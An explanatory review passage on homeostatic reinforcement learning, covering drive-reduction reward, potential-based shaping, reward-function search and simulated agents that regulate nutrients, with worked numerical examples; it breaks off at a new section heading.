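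The two exponents do different jobs. When *n* is greater than *m*, the drive grows ever more steeply with a single deficit. When *m* is greater than 1, a large deficit in one variable reduces the reward for correcting another. With *n* = 2 and *m* = 1 the meal would be worth 20 at level 4 however thirsty the agent was. (With several needs, even straight-line distance gives some gradation. If both exponents are 2 and the agent is also 6 units short of water, the meal is worth 1.3 at level 4 and 0.3 at level 8.)

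Keramati and Gutkin chose the condition on the exponents because it reproduces four facts about behaviour. Animals work harder for larger rewards, and they work harder for food when they are hungrier. A strong need weakens the motivation to satisfy other needs, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. Animals also tend to avoid risk. In the example, a guaranteed meal of 2 units gives a reward of 20 at level 4, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing gives only 16 on average, because the second half of a large meal reduces the drive by less than the first half.

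A meal becomes gradually less rewarding as the agent fills up because Keramati and Gutkin chose exponents that produce this effect, so it is an assumption of the model rather than a prediction. They suggest that the drive's curvature might come from evolution, which has confined each species to a limited range of internal states. They propose that the drive measures how improbable a state is for that species, with the probability of a state proportional to *e*<sup>−*d*(*H*)</sup>. In the example with one variable, this gives a bell curve around the set point. If the proposal is right, biologists could in principle estimate the curvature from how often healthy animals are found at each level, instead of choosing it to fit behaviour.

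Zhang and colleagues gave no rule for calculating the need factor κ from the size of a deficit. The homeostatic model improves on κ in this respect because its rule follows from the drive. For a small outcome, the reward is approximately the size of the outcome multiplied by the steepness of the drive at the current level. Older models that multiply a reward by the degree of deprivation are therefore approximations to this one.

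Multiplying models are poor approximations for large outcomes. At level 8 the steepness of the drive is 4, so a multiplying model gives 4 for one unit of food, 8 for two and 20 for five, whereas drive reduction gives 3, 4 and −5. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that, for an animal with a slight deficit, reward rises with the size of the outcome, then falls and eventually becomes negative. This prediction offers a fair test of the model, provided the experimenter makes sure that the animal can sense the size of the meal when it receives it.

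### Why maximising reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin's main mathematical result is that an agent which maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted drive. The proof takes a few lines. Let *d*<sub>0</sub> be the drive at the start and *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on the drive after each step, and suppose that the agent eventually reaches its set point, where the drive is 0. Its total discounted reward is

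(*d*<sub>0</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) + γ(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>) + γ<sup>2</sup>(*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>3</sub>) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign at the end of one step and once with a plus sign at the start of the next, where it is discounted by one more factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

total discounted reward = *d*<sub>0</sub> − (1 − γ)(*d*<sub>1</sub> + γ*d*<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>*d*<sub>3</sub> + …).

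The agent can't change its starting drive, *d*<sub>0</sub>. If γ is less than 1, it can increase the total reward only by reducing the sum in the last bracket, which is the total discounted drive.

The agent at level 4, with a drive of 36, can reach level 10 by more than one route. If it eats three meals in a row, it passes through levels 6, 8 and 10 and receives rewards of 20, 12 and 4. If it first lets itself fall to level 2 and then eats four meals, its rewards are −28, 28, 20, 12 and 4. Both routes give a total reward of 36, so without discounting the agent would have no reason to prefer the first, although the second takes it closer to starvation. With γ = 0.9, the first route is worth 34.0 and the second 24.8.

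Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards to keep its body stable, and they offer this as an explanation of why animals discount. The argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent that received a penalty equal to its drive after every step would collect −20 on the first route and −120 on the second, and would choose correctly without discounting. The theory therefore explains discounting only if reward in animals tracks the change in drive.

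Thermal pleasure offers some support for this, since the people in Cabanac's baths stopped finding warmth pleasant once their temperature returned to normal. An agent rewarded for reducing its drive likewise gets no reward once it has reached its set point, whereas one rewarded for being at its set point would keep getting reward for as long as it stayed there. Proposals for machines do not always make this distinction. The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) bases reward on the "homeostatic status" of internal states, a phrase that could describe either kind of agent.

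Minimising total drive doesn't always mean taking the most direct route to the set point. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its usual level but helps to clear an infection. Accepting a larger deviation now therefore reduces the total deviation over time. They also note that the homeostatic reward is related to potential-based shaping, a way of speeding up learning with extra rewards.

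The proof concerns the best policy, and an agent that is still learning could die before finding it, because it must visit a state to learn that moving further from the set point is punishing there. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that initially knew nothing and could raise or lower its single internal variable by one unit at each step. It started 30 units from the set point and never went more than 40 units away in a million steps. Among 100,000 such agents observed for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. A long run of steps in the same direction is improbable, and each time the agent turns back, it returns to states where it has already learned which direction is worse.

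This result is encouraging, but the simulation made the task easier because the agent's internal variable changed only through the agent's own actions. A real animal grows hungrier while it explores, and it may not find food in time however cautiously it behaves.

### Responding before the need arises

After animals learn that a cue predicts cold, they begin to shiver when the cue appears, and their temperature rises above normal before the cold arrives. A simple thermostat would not do this, because body temperature is still normal when the cue appears.

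Keramati and Gutkin show why a homeostatic agent would warm itself before the cold arrives. Suppose a cue signals that cold will lower body temperature by 2 °C, after which it will return to normal, and the agent can warm itself when the cue appears. Let the drive again be the square of the deviation and γ be 0.9. If the agent does nothing, it gets no reward at the cue, a discounted reward of −3.6 when the cold arrives and +3.24 when its temperature recovers, for a total of −0.36. If it warms itself by 1 °C, it gets a reward of −1 immediately. The cold then takes it from 1 °C above the set point to 1 °C below, for a reward of zero, and recovery brings +0.81, so the total is −0.19. Warming itself by the full 2 °C is worse than doing nothing, with a total of −0.40. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when γ is close to 1, the best response is to warm by about half the coming drop.

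The curvature of the drive matters here too. If the drive were simply the distance from the setpoint, doing nothing would be worth −0.18 and warming by 1 °C −0.19, so the agent would have no reason to shiver early. Exchanging one large deviation for two small ones is worthwhile only if large deviations count for disproportionately more. Discounting also matters, since at γ = 1 the rewards for every option add up to zero. Keramati and Gutkin predict that drugs that change how steeply an animal discounts the future will also change how readily it responds in advance.

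In their 2014 paper, Keramati and Gutkin compared the model with an experiment on alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Rats received an injection of alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. On the first day their temperature fell well below normal, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to produce heat in response to the cue.

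In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent that saw the cue could either start a warming response or do nothing, and the simulated alcohol followed an hour later. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of the reductions in drive over the next 24 hours. On average across 500 agents, the warming response became steadily more frequent and temperature fell less. When the cue came without alcohol, the agents overheated, as the rats had. Yoshida and colleagues describe a similar simulation in which cold followed a bell and the agent learned to shiver only at the bell.

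The simulation shows that reward for reducing drive is enough to select a useful response, but the agents had only two options at the cue, so it does not show that an agent would invent one. Keramati and Gutkin still see the result as an advantage over the incentive salience model. In that model, the need factor κ is 1 when the cue appears because the animal's temperature is normal, so its bodily state does not increase the cue's incentive salience.

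Reward and value differ in this example. The early shiver has a negative immediate reward because it moves temperature away from the set point. The agent shivers anyway because waiting has an even lower value. If reward corresponds to pleasantness, the agent is accepting something mildly unpleasant to avoid something worse, and an observer who inferred its pleasure from its choices would mistake the unpleasant shiver for a pleasant one.

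### Can the model explain the salt lever?

The salt lever, which attracted sodium-depleted rats before they had tasted salt in their new state, is a harder test.

The reward formula itself produces the reversal. Suppose a pulse of salt solution adds 2 units of sodium. The reward is −4 for a rat at its set point and 20 for a rat that is 6 units short. Zhang and colleagues had to switch formulas when a reward changed sign, but here a single formula covers both cases.

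The model also makes a different prediction about stronger and weaker solutions. For a rat at its set point, solutions that add 1, 2 and 3 units of sodium give rewards of −1, −4 and −9. If the rat is 6 units short, they give rewards of 11, 20 and 27, so the strongest solution goes from least to most rewarding. Zhang and colleagues expected the opposite, so a test with several concentrations would bear on both models.

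The reward for salt does not fully explain the rats' behavior, because they responded to the lever before any salt arrived. The agent's response at that point depends on how it stored what it learned. Suppose it stored a single number for the lever, called a cached value, which is −4 after training. The value is still −4 when the agent becomes depleted, so the agent would avoid the lever when it next appeared, unlike the rats. The first taste of salt then produces a prediction error of 20 − (−4) = 24. If the agent adds a tenth of each error to its estimate and the deficit stays the same, the value rises to −1.6 after one taste and +0.56 after two.

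Now suppose the agent has learned that the lever predicts 2 units of sodium. It can put this prediction and its current deficit into the reward formula and immediately get a reward of 20, even if it has never tasted salt while depleted or been depleted before.

Keramati and Gutkin discuss both possibilities and assign them to different learning systems. In their account, habits rely on cached values and cannot adjust to a new need for a specific outcome. Responses to cues rely on a reward recomputed from the predicted outcome, so they can change without the animal tasting the outcome again. Goal-directed actions also use predicted outcomes, but the animal seems to update the reward only by tasting the outcome again, as Dickinson and Balleine's rats did.

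This division agrees with the experiments, but Keramati and Gutkin derive it from those experiments rather than from the formula, since an agent with drive-reduction reward could use either method. The model can therefore accommodate the salt-lever result but does not predict it, and an agent that uses the same reward with cached values will fail the test.

Keramati and Gutkin also consider a shortcut for habits, multiplying all cached values by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. Hunger would then make an animal more vigorous in all its habits, including those that lead to water. This rule is exact only if all deficits have grown in the same proportion. It would fail for the salt lever in the same way as the multiplicative formula for wanting. If the animal had no deficits during training, the rule would divide by zero.

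Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, simulated the salt-lever experiment with an ordinary learner, which kept avoiding the lever after depletion. They object that homeostatic models learn a single value, so they too must experience a reward again after a need changes. This is true of agents that cache values, but the 2011 paper had already described recomputing the reward instead.

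Having the agent learn a separate value for each internal state does not by itself solve the problem. The agent has never encountered the salt lever while depleted, so it has no experience from which to learn the lever's value in that state. It might guess the value from similar situations, but Millidge and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the guess will be correct.

Their own solution stores several values for each cue, one for each kind of reward. The salt value is the amount of salt that usually follows the lever, whether or not the animal wants salt. At the moment of choice, the agent multiplies each value by its current need and adds up the results. They suggest making the need proportional to the set point minus the current level, so that it is positive when the body has too little salt and negative when it has too much. An agent like this approached the simulated salt lever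 immediately after depletion, without having to predict step by step what would follow.

In this model the needs don't interact, so thirst does not reduce the appeal of food, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's model it does. The models also differ at the set point, where the need is zero. An agent in this model should be indifferent to salt there, but under drive reduction strong salt is a punishment because it would push the agent past the set point.

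### Wanting or liking?

Keramati and Gutkin treat the effect of deprivation as an effect on wanting. In 2014 they described the greater reward of food for a hungry animal as a "formal extension" of the incentive concept in the theory of incentive salience. Their evidence fits that description because it comes from experiments that measure when a rat gives up pressing a lever as each portion of food requires more presses. Hungrier rats hold out longer. The people who fasted for 24 hours showed that willingness to press and enjoyment of the food can change in different directions.

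Later papers also relate the model to wanting. Yoshida and colleagues write that its state-dependent values account for "incentive sensitization", which usually refers to the lasting growth of wanting in addiction. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model to dopamine responses to the taste of salt, and again links dopamine to wanting and learning.

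Keramati and Gutkin's label for the reward is not decisive, because incentive salience can attach to a cue, whereas the reward in their model belongs to the outcome and depends on how the outcome changes the internal state. Alliesthesia also acts at the outcome, by changing the pleasantness of a taste, and this pleasantness changes with need in the same direction as the model's reward. In their 2014 paper, Keramati and Gutkin cite Cabanac's article on the physiological role of pleasure to support the idea that reward comes from usefulness to the body.

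The reward then works in a way that looks less like liking, because it corrects the agent's values, which determine its choices. The model includes no reaction to the outcome other than this correction. Explaining Berridge's experiments also requires two quantities that can vary independently, because rats without dopamine stop seeking food but still like its taste. The model has only one reward, and anything that changes it will eventually change the agent's choices.

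Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, separate drive reduction from pleasure even further. They argue that the signal that sustains an animal's interest in a food arises inside the body during digestion and is subliminal (the animal is not aware of it). This signal depends on the animal's internal state, as reward does in the homeostatic model. In their account, earlier signals such as taste are secondary or "proxy" rewards, which help the animal learn and plan but do not sustain its interest by themselves.

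Dana Small, one of these researchers, and Justin Sung argue in *In defense of pleasure* (2025) that the pleasure of eating does not drive the obesity epidemic. They blame unhealthy diets that make people less sensitive to the internal signals behind food reward. Their argument depends on pleasure and food reward being different things.

If so, the closest biological counterpart of drive reduction is a digestive signal that people do not notice, and most of it comes after they have finished enjoying the food. This signal could still be connected to pleasure, since swallowed sugar changed how pleasant the next sip tasted in Cabanac's experiments. But the signal would then be a cause of alliesthesia, and what people found pleasant would still be the taste.

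## Homeostatic agents compared with agents given a fixed reward

An agent that gets a point for every meal earns as much for its tenth meal as for its first. If food is always within reach and nothing else earns points, the agent should keep eating forever.

A homeostatic agent would stop eating once it had enough energy. For the agent that starts 6 units short of energy and gains 2 units from each meal, the first meal gives a reward of 20, the fourth −4 and the tenth −52. It does best to stop after three meals, even without a rule for stopping, and can then turn to another need.

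An agent can also have both kinds of reward, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model of overeating. They added a constant bonus *T* to the drive reduction for very palatable food, so this food gave extra reward however full the agent was. Their simulated agent started 50 units below its set point. With ordinary food, it ate until it reached the set point and stayed there. With palatable food of the same nutritional content, it ate more in total and settled above the set point.

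When the drive is the square of the distance from the set point, a bonus *T* for a meal of size *K* has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/2*K*. In the example, a bonus of 4 is equivalent to moving the set point from 10 to 11, or to making the agent underestimate its energy level by 1 unit. Someone who only watched the agent eat could not tell whether it had a fixed bonus for this food, had a higher set point or underestimated its energy level. It is similarly difficult to distinguish fixed from need-dependent reward by watching behaviour, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

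### Internal variables as part of the state

A reward function in reinforcement learning assigns a number to each state, or to each step from one state to the next. Drive reduction is an ordinary reward function if the state includes the internal variables. It always assigns 20 to a step from energy level 4 to level 6, and −4 to a step from level 10 to level 12. The reward for a meal seems to vary only if we describe the event as "the agent eats" and leave out the agent's energy level.

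*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) divides an agent's environment into an external part and an internal part, and places the source of all reward in the internal part. Textbook diagrams, by contrast, show rewards coming from the environment as if from the outside world. In an animal, the food is outside but the reward signal arises in the brain. For a robot's learning program, the battery is as much a part of the environment as the charging station. The learning algorithm works the same way whatever the source of the reward, so a homeostatic agent is not a new kind of learner.

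This argument is correct, but the two agents still differ because drive reduction takes the energy level as an input and a point per meal does not. The argument also applies to animals. A rat's reaction to salt may follow one unchanging rule that takes both the taste and the rat's sodium level into account, and we would still call the result alliesthesia.

The argument does show that what the agent can sense matters. Suppose a homeostatic agent can't sense its own energy level and eats equally often at levels 4 and 10. The same meal gives it a reward of 20 at level 4 and −4 at level 10, but it can't tell the two cases apart. If it stores a single value for the meal, it will learn the average, which is 8, and will eat at both levels, so its behaviour won't depend on need even though its reward does.

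### Need-dependent value from a fixed reward

The reverse can also happen. Consider an agent that gets 1 point for every step it stays alive and nothing for eating. With energy *E*, it will live for *E* more steps if it finds no food. If the discount factor γ is 0.5, its value is

*V*(*E*) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … + 0.5<sup>*E*−1</sup> = 2(1 − 0.5<sup>*E*</sup>).

Food that adds two steps of life therefore raises the agent's value by

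*V*(*E* + 2) − *V*(*E*) = 1.5 × 0.5<sup>*E*</sup>.

The food adds 0.75 at *E* = 1 and 0.1875 at *E* = 3. It is worth four times as much when the agent is closer to starving, even though the agent's reward is always 1 point per step.

This need-dependence occurs when the agent gets the food as well as when it anticipates it. If the food turns up unexpectedly during a step, the agent's prediction error is 1 + 0.5*V*(*E* + 1) − *V*(*E*), which also equals 1.5 × 0.5<sup>*E*</sup>. So an agent with a fixed reward can have an internal signal on getting the food that is larger when it needs the food more. If alliesthesia required only such a signal, this agent would have it too.

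However, the signal differs from alliesthesia in two ways. It disappears when the agent fully expects the food, because the prediction error is then zero. The women in the caramel experiment must soon have expected each sample, but their ratings kept changing. The value of food in this example also never becomes negative, however much energy the agent has. To make overeating unattractive, the designer would have to give it a bad consequence, such as a risk of death.

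The effect of need on value also depends heavily on discounting. With discount factor γ, the food adds γ<sup>*E*</sup>(1 + γ) to the value. When γ = 0.99, this is 1.97 at *E* = 1 and 1.93 at *E* = 3, so need makes almost no difference. Without discounting, the food is always worth two extra steps. Need would matter more if the agent had to search for food, because an agent with little energy may die before it finds the next meal.

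The most important difference is that the fixed-reward agent has to discover that food matters more when energy is low, which it could do by running low or by planning with an accurate model of its own body. A homeostatic agent's reward changes with its deficit the first time the deficit occurs. In this respect the homeostatic agent is closer to the sodium-depleted rats, which liked strong salt the first time they were depleted.

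### Rewarding meals or penalising hunger

Need-dependent reward can take more than one form. A designer can reward the agent for each meal that reduces its drive, or penalise it at every step for the drive it still has. A theorem about potential-based shaping implies that the same behaviour is best in both cases, even though the first sounds like a life of pleasures and the second like a life of discomforts.

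Extra rewards meant to speed up learning can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in a lecture titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a well-known case. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal.

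Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found how to prevent this. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and gives the agent an extra reward of

*F* = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

for moving from *s* to *s′*. If Φ is higher nearer the goal, approaching it earns something and retreating from it costs something. When we add up the discounted extra rewards over the agent's whole future, each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. The total is −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the starting state. The agent can't change this total by anything it does, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only safe form in general: any other added reward may change the best policy unless we know more about the environment. (Multiplying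 all rewards by the same positive number is also harmless.)

A homeostatic agent would fall into the cyclist's trap if its designer rewarded decreases in drive without punishing increases. It would go without food to make its later meals more rewarding. With γ = 0.9, the agent at level 4 gets a total discounted reward of 34.0 for eating three meals in a row. If increases in drive were not punished, it could get 52.8 by first letting itself fall to level 2 and then eating four meals.

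To compare rewarding meals with penalising hunger, let *d* be the drive before a step and *d′* the drive after it, and choose −*d* as the potential. The shaping reward is then *d* − γ*d′*, and drive reduction splits into two parts:

*d* − *d′* = −(1 − γ)*d′* + (*d* − γ*d′*).

The term −(1 − γ)*d′* is a penalty for the drive that remains after the step. The rest is potential-based shaping, so an agent rewarded for reducing its drive has the same best policy as one that receives only the penalty. At γ = 1 the penalty is zero and only the shaping is left, which also shows why Keramati and Gutkin's agent needs to discount the future.

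The table compares the two schemes for the usual meal of 2 units, with γ = 0.9 and no change in the agent's energy if it skips the meal.

| Energy level before the meal | Reward for drive reduction | Penalty scheme: agent eats | Penalty scheme: agent doesn't eat | Advantage of eating under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | −1.6 | −3.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 12 | −0.4 | −1.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
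| 9 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | −4 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

When the designer rewards drive reduction, the agent's reward for eating falls from 20 to −4 as it fills up. Under the penalty, the reward for eating rises from −1.6 at level 4 to 0 at level 8, so it is higher when the agent hardly needs food. If we equated reward with pleasantness, the agent rewarded for drive reduction would show alliesthesia and the penalised agent would mostly show the reverse. Yet both agents should eat the same meals at the same times. They share the same advantage of eating over not eating, shown in the last column, which shrinks and changes sign in the same way as drive reduction but is a tenth as large.

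Some researchers have built the penalised version. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), an agent moves around a square world with two resources and learns to minimise its total discounted drive. Its internal levels drift even when it does nothing, and it has to rest when it is tired. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021), describes an animal's drive as a measure of its "discomfort or negative affect". On this description the agent is trying to escape discomfort, whereas Keramati and Gutkin describe an agent seeking reward. The mathematics of the best policy doesn't favour either description.

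Some obvious experiments would also fail to distinguish the two kinds of agent. Keramati and Gutkin predict that an animal offered two outcomes, one that reduces its drive and one that increases it, will take the drive-reducing one first. If the prediction holds, it will support the idea that animals minimise discounted drive, but an animal penalised for hunger would choose the same order.

### When the two schemes come apart

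The theorem applies only if the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the agent. The potential may depend only on the state, so the state has to include the internal variables. Ng and colleagues' proof, as Klassen presents it, is for a finite number of states. Without discounting, every policy must eventually lead to a state that the agent can't leave and where it gets no further reward, and the potential of that state has to be zero.

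The final state matters for homeostatic agents even with discounting, because many of them can die. Suppose an agent's drive will stay at 36 for 20 steps, until food arrives and brings it to zero, but the agent can also take a fatal action that ends the simulation at once. With γ = 0.9, the penalised agent's discounted penalties total 31.1 if it waits, but it receives only one step's penalty, 3.6, if it dies, so it should choose to die. An agent rewarded for drive reduction gets 4.9 for waiting and nothing for dying, so it should wait.

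This happens because ending the simulation cancels all the later penalties. The designer can restore the equivalence by adding a final penalty of γ times the drive at death, here 32.4, which brings the total penalty for dying to 36. A difference in behaviour between two such agents may therefore come only from how their designers treated death, so it doesn't show that one agent's meals are pleasant and the other's hunger is unpleasant.

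The agents may be no easier to tell apart while they are learning than after they have learned. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that shaping can be replaced by a change in the agent's initial Q-values, which are its estimates of the value of taking a particular action in a particular state. An agent without shaping that starts with the potential added to its Q-values makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent with shaping. For many ways of choosing actions, the two also behave indistinguishably. A penalised agent that starts with low Q-values for states of high drive could therefore learn exactly like an agent rewarded for its meals.

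This equivalence is harder to arrange in a large neural network, where a designer can't simply set a separate starting estimate for every state, so the choice of reward makes a practical difference. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several homeostatic rewards for agents that had to control their own bodies and found that rewards based on the change in drive worked best. This gives engineers a good reason to reward drive reduction, but only because it helps agents learn, not because the reward resembles pleasure.

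*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' theorem to all changes in reward that preserve the best policies. It covers programs that infer a reward function from behaviour, and cites evidence that combining behaviour from several tasks narrows down the possible rewards. But in any task where the theorem's conditions hold, rewarding meals and penalising hunger would still lead to the same choices.

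Berridge avoided this problem in rats by using taste reactivity, in which licking shows a positive reaction and gaping a negative one, whatever the rat chooses. A standard homeostatic agent has no such reaction. We can read the reward in its code, but whether the reward is positive or negative may depend only on which of two equivalent schemes the designer preferred.

Two agents that behave the same way might still differ in whether they like anything. If so, the evidence for liking would have to come from how the reward signal works inside the agent, and sensible eating would be very weak evidence.

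### Searching for the best reward function

If a fixed reward can produce need-dependent behaviour, it is unclear why evolution would have made reward depend on need. Singh and colleagues investigated this with simulated agents that differed only in their reward functions. They judged each agent by its fitness, a measure separate from reward that represented reproductive success.

The agents lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the two corners varied from one lifetime to the next. Eating relieved an agent's hunger for one step. Drinking relieved its thirst, which then returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. A thirsty agent could not eat. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry, and drinking did not directly increase it.

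Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Each function assigned a reward between −1 and 1 to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The agents started with no prior knowledge and learned by trial and error over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so the penalty for thirst in a hungry agent was 0.04. When the agent was not hungry, the function gave 1.0 if it was thirsty and 0.5 if it was not, but Singh and colleagues disregard this difference because an agent is so rarely free of hunger. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. Some reward functions penalised thirst so heavily that the agents drank a great deal and didn't eat often enough.

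So a fitness measure that did not include thirst favoured a reward that did. This is a plausible model of how evolution could produce need-dependent reward. A later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an agent with unlimited time, a stable environment and a good enough learning method could reach the fittest behaviour with a reward for eating alone. It would learn the value of water, much as the agent in the survival example learns the value of food. Real lifetimes are too short for this, which suggests that need-dependent reward serves to make up for the learner's limits.

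Potential-based shaping could not do all of this, because its influence fades as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues illustrate this limit using agents that had to open boxes to find food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave hungry agents more reward for a half-open box than for a closed one, so they practised opening boxes before there was food inside and could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Shaping would have helped only if its effect had lasted through those 10,000 steps.

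The thirst result is weaker evidence for anything like alliesthesia. Singh and colleagues limited the search to rewards based on hunger and thirst, each of which was either present or absent, so the reward could not vary with the size of a deficit. The reward also depended on whether the agent was thirsty, not on the act of drinking. It resembles the running penalty, and the meal and hunger table shows that we can infer little from the sign of such a signal.

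Another of their experiments shows that the best reward may depend on an internal state unrelated to bodily need. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors, where the bird couldn't see it from a distance. Birds rewarded only for eating got stuck where they had previously found food and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while birds that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently, and birds with this reward ate 408.7 worms. This reward required an internal record of the bird's past actions, which has no set point and which the bird doesn't need in the way it needs food.

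### Trained agents with simulated bodies

Keramati and Gutkin's agents could choose from only a few actions. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent the policy and the values, has made it possible to train homeostatic agents that control a whole body.

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated animal with four legs and eight motorised joints. It lived in a walled area with ten red and ten blue food balls. Its two internal variables were its levels of a red and a blue nutrient, each with a set point of 0. Eating a ball raised the matching level by 0.1, and both levels fell slowly all the time. If either went below −1 or above 1, the animal died. It could sense the position of its body, the direction and distance of nearby food, and its two nutrient levels.

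The reward was 100 times the reduction in drive, where the drive was the sum of the squared distances from the two set points. Ignoring the slow fall in nutrients, a red ball was worth 9 to an animal whose red nutrient was at −0.5, 1 at −0.1 and −1 at the set point. Yoshida and colleagues also subtracted small penalties for tilting the body and using the motors. These followed a fixed rule that ignored hunger, so the reward was not purely homeostatic. The animals trained for up to 150 million steps, or nearly three months of simulated time.

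Yoshida and colleagues then stopped all learning and tested the animals with a method from nutritional biology. They gave balls of every colour the same mixture of the two nutrients, so an animal could not get enough of one without getting too much or too little of the other. They measured how much of each nutrient the animals took in over 8,000 steps, with 20 runs for each mixture, and used only the runs in which the animal survived.

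Biologists have described several ways in which real animals, such as locusts, compromise between nutrients, and the simulated animals reproduced three of them. The reward was the same in all three cases, and the differences came from the animals' metabolism. When the nutrients were independent, the animals got as close as they could to the ideal intake of both. When a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, the total excess of one roughly matched the total shortage of the other. When excess or shortage of the red nutrient had no effect, the animals regulated only the blue. Yoshida and colleagues could also move the animals gradually from the first pattern towards the last by weighting deviations in the blue nutrient up to 16 times as heavily as deviations in the red.

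Under the training conditions, animals with independent nutrients chose balls the colour of the nutrient they lacked. They kept doing this in the test even when it no longer worked. When they lacked the blue nutrient, they seem to have gone on collecting blue balls, which now contained mostly red nutrient, and took in far too much of it. They could sense the growing excess, but with learning switched off they could not correct what they had learned about blue balls.

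These experiments measured intake, food choice and survival. They show that agents rewarded for drive reduction can learn behaviour ranging from moving their legs to balancing a diet. Apart from the programmed reward, the experiments had no measure of the response to receiving food. After training, the reward was no longer used, and the agents chose food using a fixed network that took their nutrient levels as inputs. They stopped eating because they had learned to stop at their current nutrient levels, not because the latest mouthful was unpleasant, as it was for the women with the caramels.

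According to a 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues, homeostatic reward has also worked in a physical robot. Earlier simulated agents learned to walk, navigate and forage from the same kind of reward. A physical robot is a harder test of the learning method, but we still can't infer from its behavior which kind of reward it learned from. A robot that kept its variables near their set points could have learned to do so from rewards for meals, from penalties or from points for survival.

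### One learner for each need

A single reward number combines all the agent's needs. In 2023 Zack Dulberg and colleagues proposed giving each need its own learner instead. As Yoshida and colleagues describe it, each learner is meant to regulate one internal variable, and the learners compete when the agent chooses an action. The results suggest that this division helps an agent learn efficiently in complex and changing environments. Dulberg and colleagues connect the division with the idea that a person has multiple selves.

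Separate learners have one advantage for the comparison with liking, because they keep separate signals for food and warmth, which can be pleasant in different ways at the same time. In an agent with one reward, a meal that relieves hunger while the agent is getting colder may produce a reward near zero. With separate learners, the food learner would record a gain and the temperature learner a loss. But using separate learners doesn't determine whether each is rewarded for reducing its own drive or penalised for the drive itself. The shaping theorem applies to each learner separately if the theorem's conditions hold.

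### Newer agents

A more recent preprint, *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning*, reports that an agent can keep acquiring skills when its motivation comes only from its body. This is evidence of what homeostatic reward can achieve, but an agent rewarded for survival might learn many of the same skills, since it too would need food and water.

*Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) departs further from the idea that a meal is rewarding. Its agents minimise a combination of deviations from the set points and the effort of moving. The researchers calculated the best behaviour directly in the simplest environments and used evolutionary algorithms, which select networks by performance, in more complex ones. When resources were sparse, the agents showed signs of planning ahead. An evolved agent need not receive any reward when it eats,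 or have an internal signal that marks the meal as good. Its behaviour can depend on need because selection favoured networks that respond to internal state.

Yoshida (2025) points out that a homeostatic agent's reward is a function of successive internal states. An agent that senses those states therefore already has the information it needs to work out its latest reward. If its network also has a memory, it may learn during training how to use this information, and then keep adapting without further changes to the network. Its body's response to the last meal could then affect its next choice, even after training has ended. Yoshida designed a test in which the agent must maintain homeostasis by choosing between options whose effects change over time. An agent that could do this might have discovered that the blue balls no longer contained what it needed.

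## Taste as an early estimate of bodily benefit

A drink takes effect slowly. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* (Grove, Gray and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of the dopamine neurons recorded in thirsty mice became active about ten minutes after the mice began to drink, roughly when the water was reaching the blood. If reward were the reduction of a need, it would often come too late for an animal to learn which of its actions had produced it. The simulated animals that ate red and blue balls did not have this problem because their nutrient levels rose as soon as they ate.

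A second problem for drive reduction is that food or water delivered straight into the blood or stomach often fails to work as a reward, even though it meets the need as well as eating or drinking does.

### Water by mouth and water by tube

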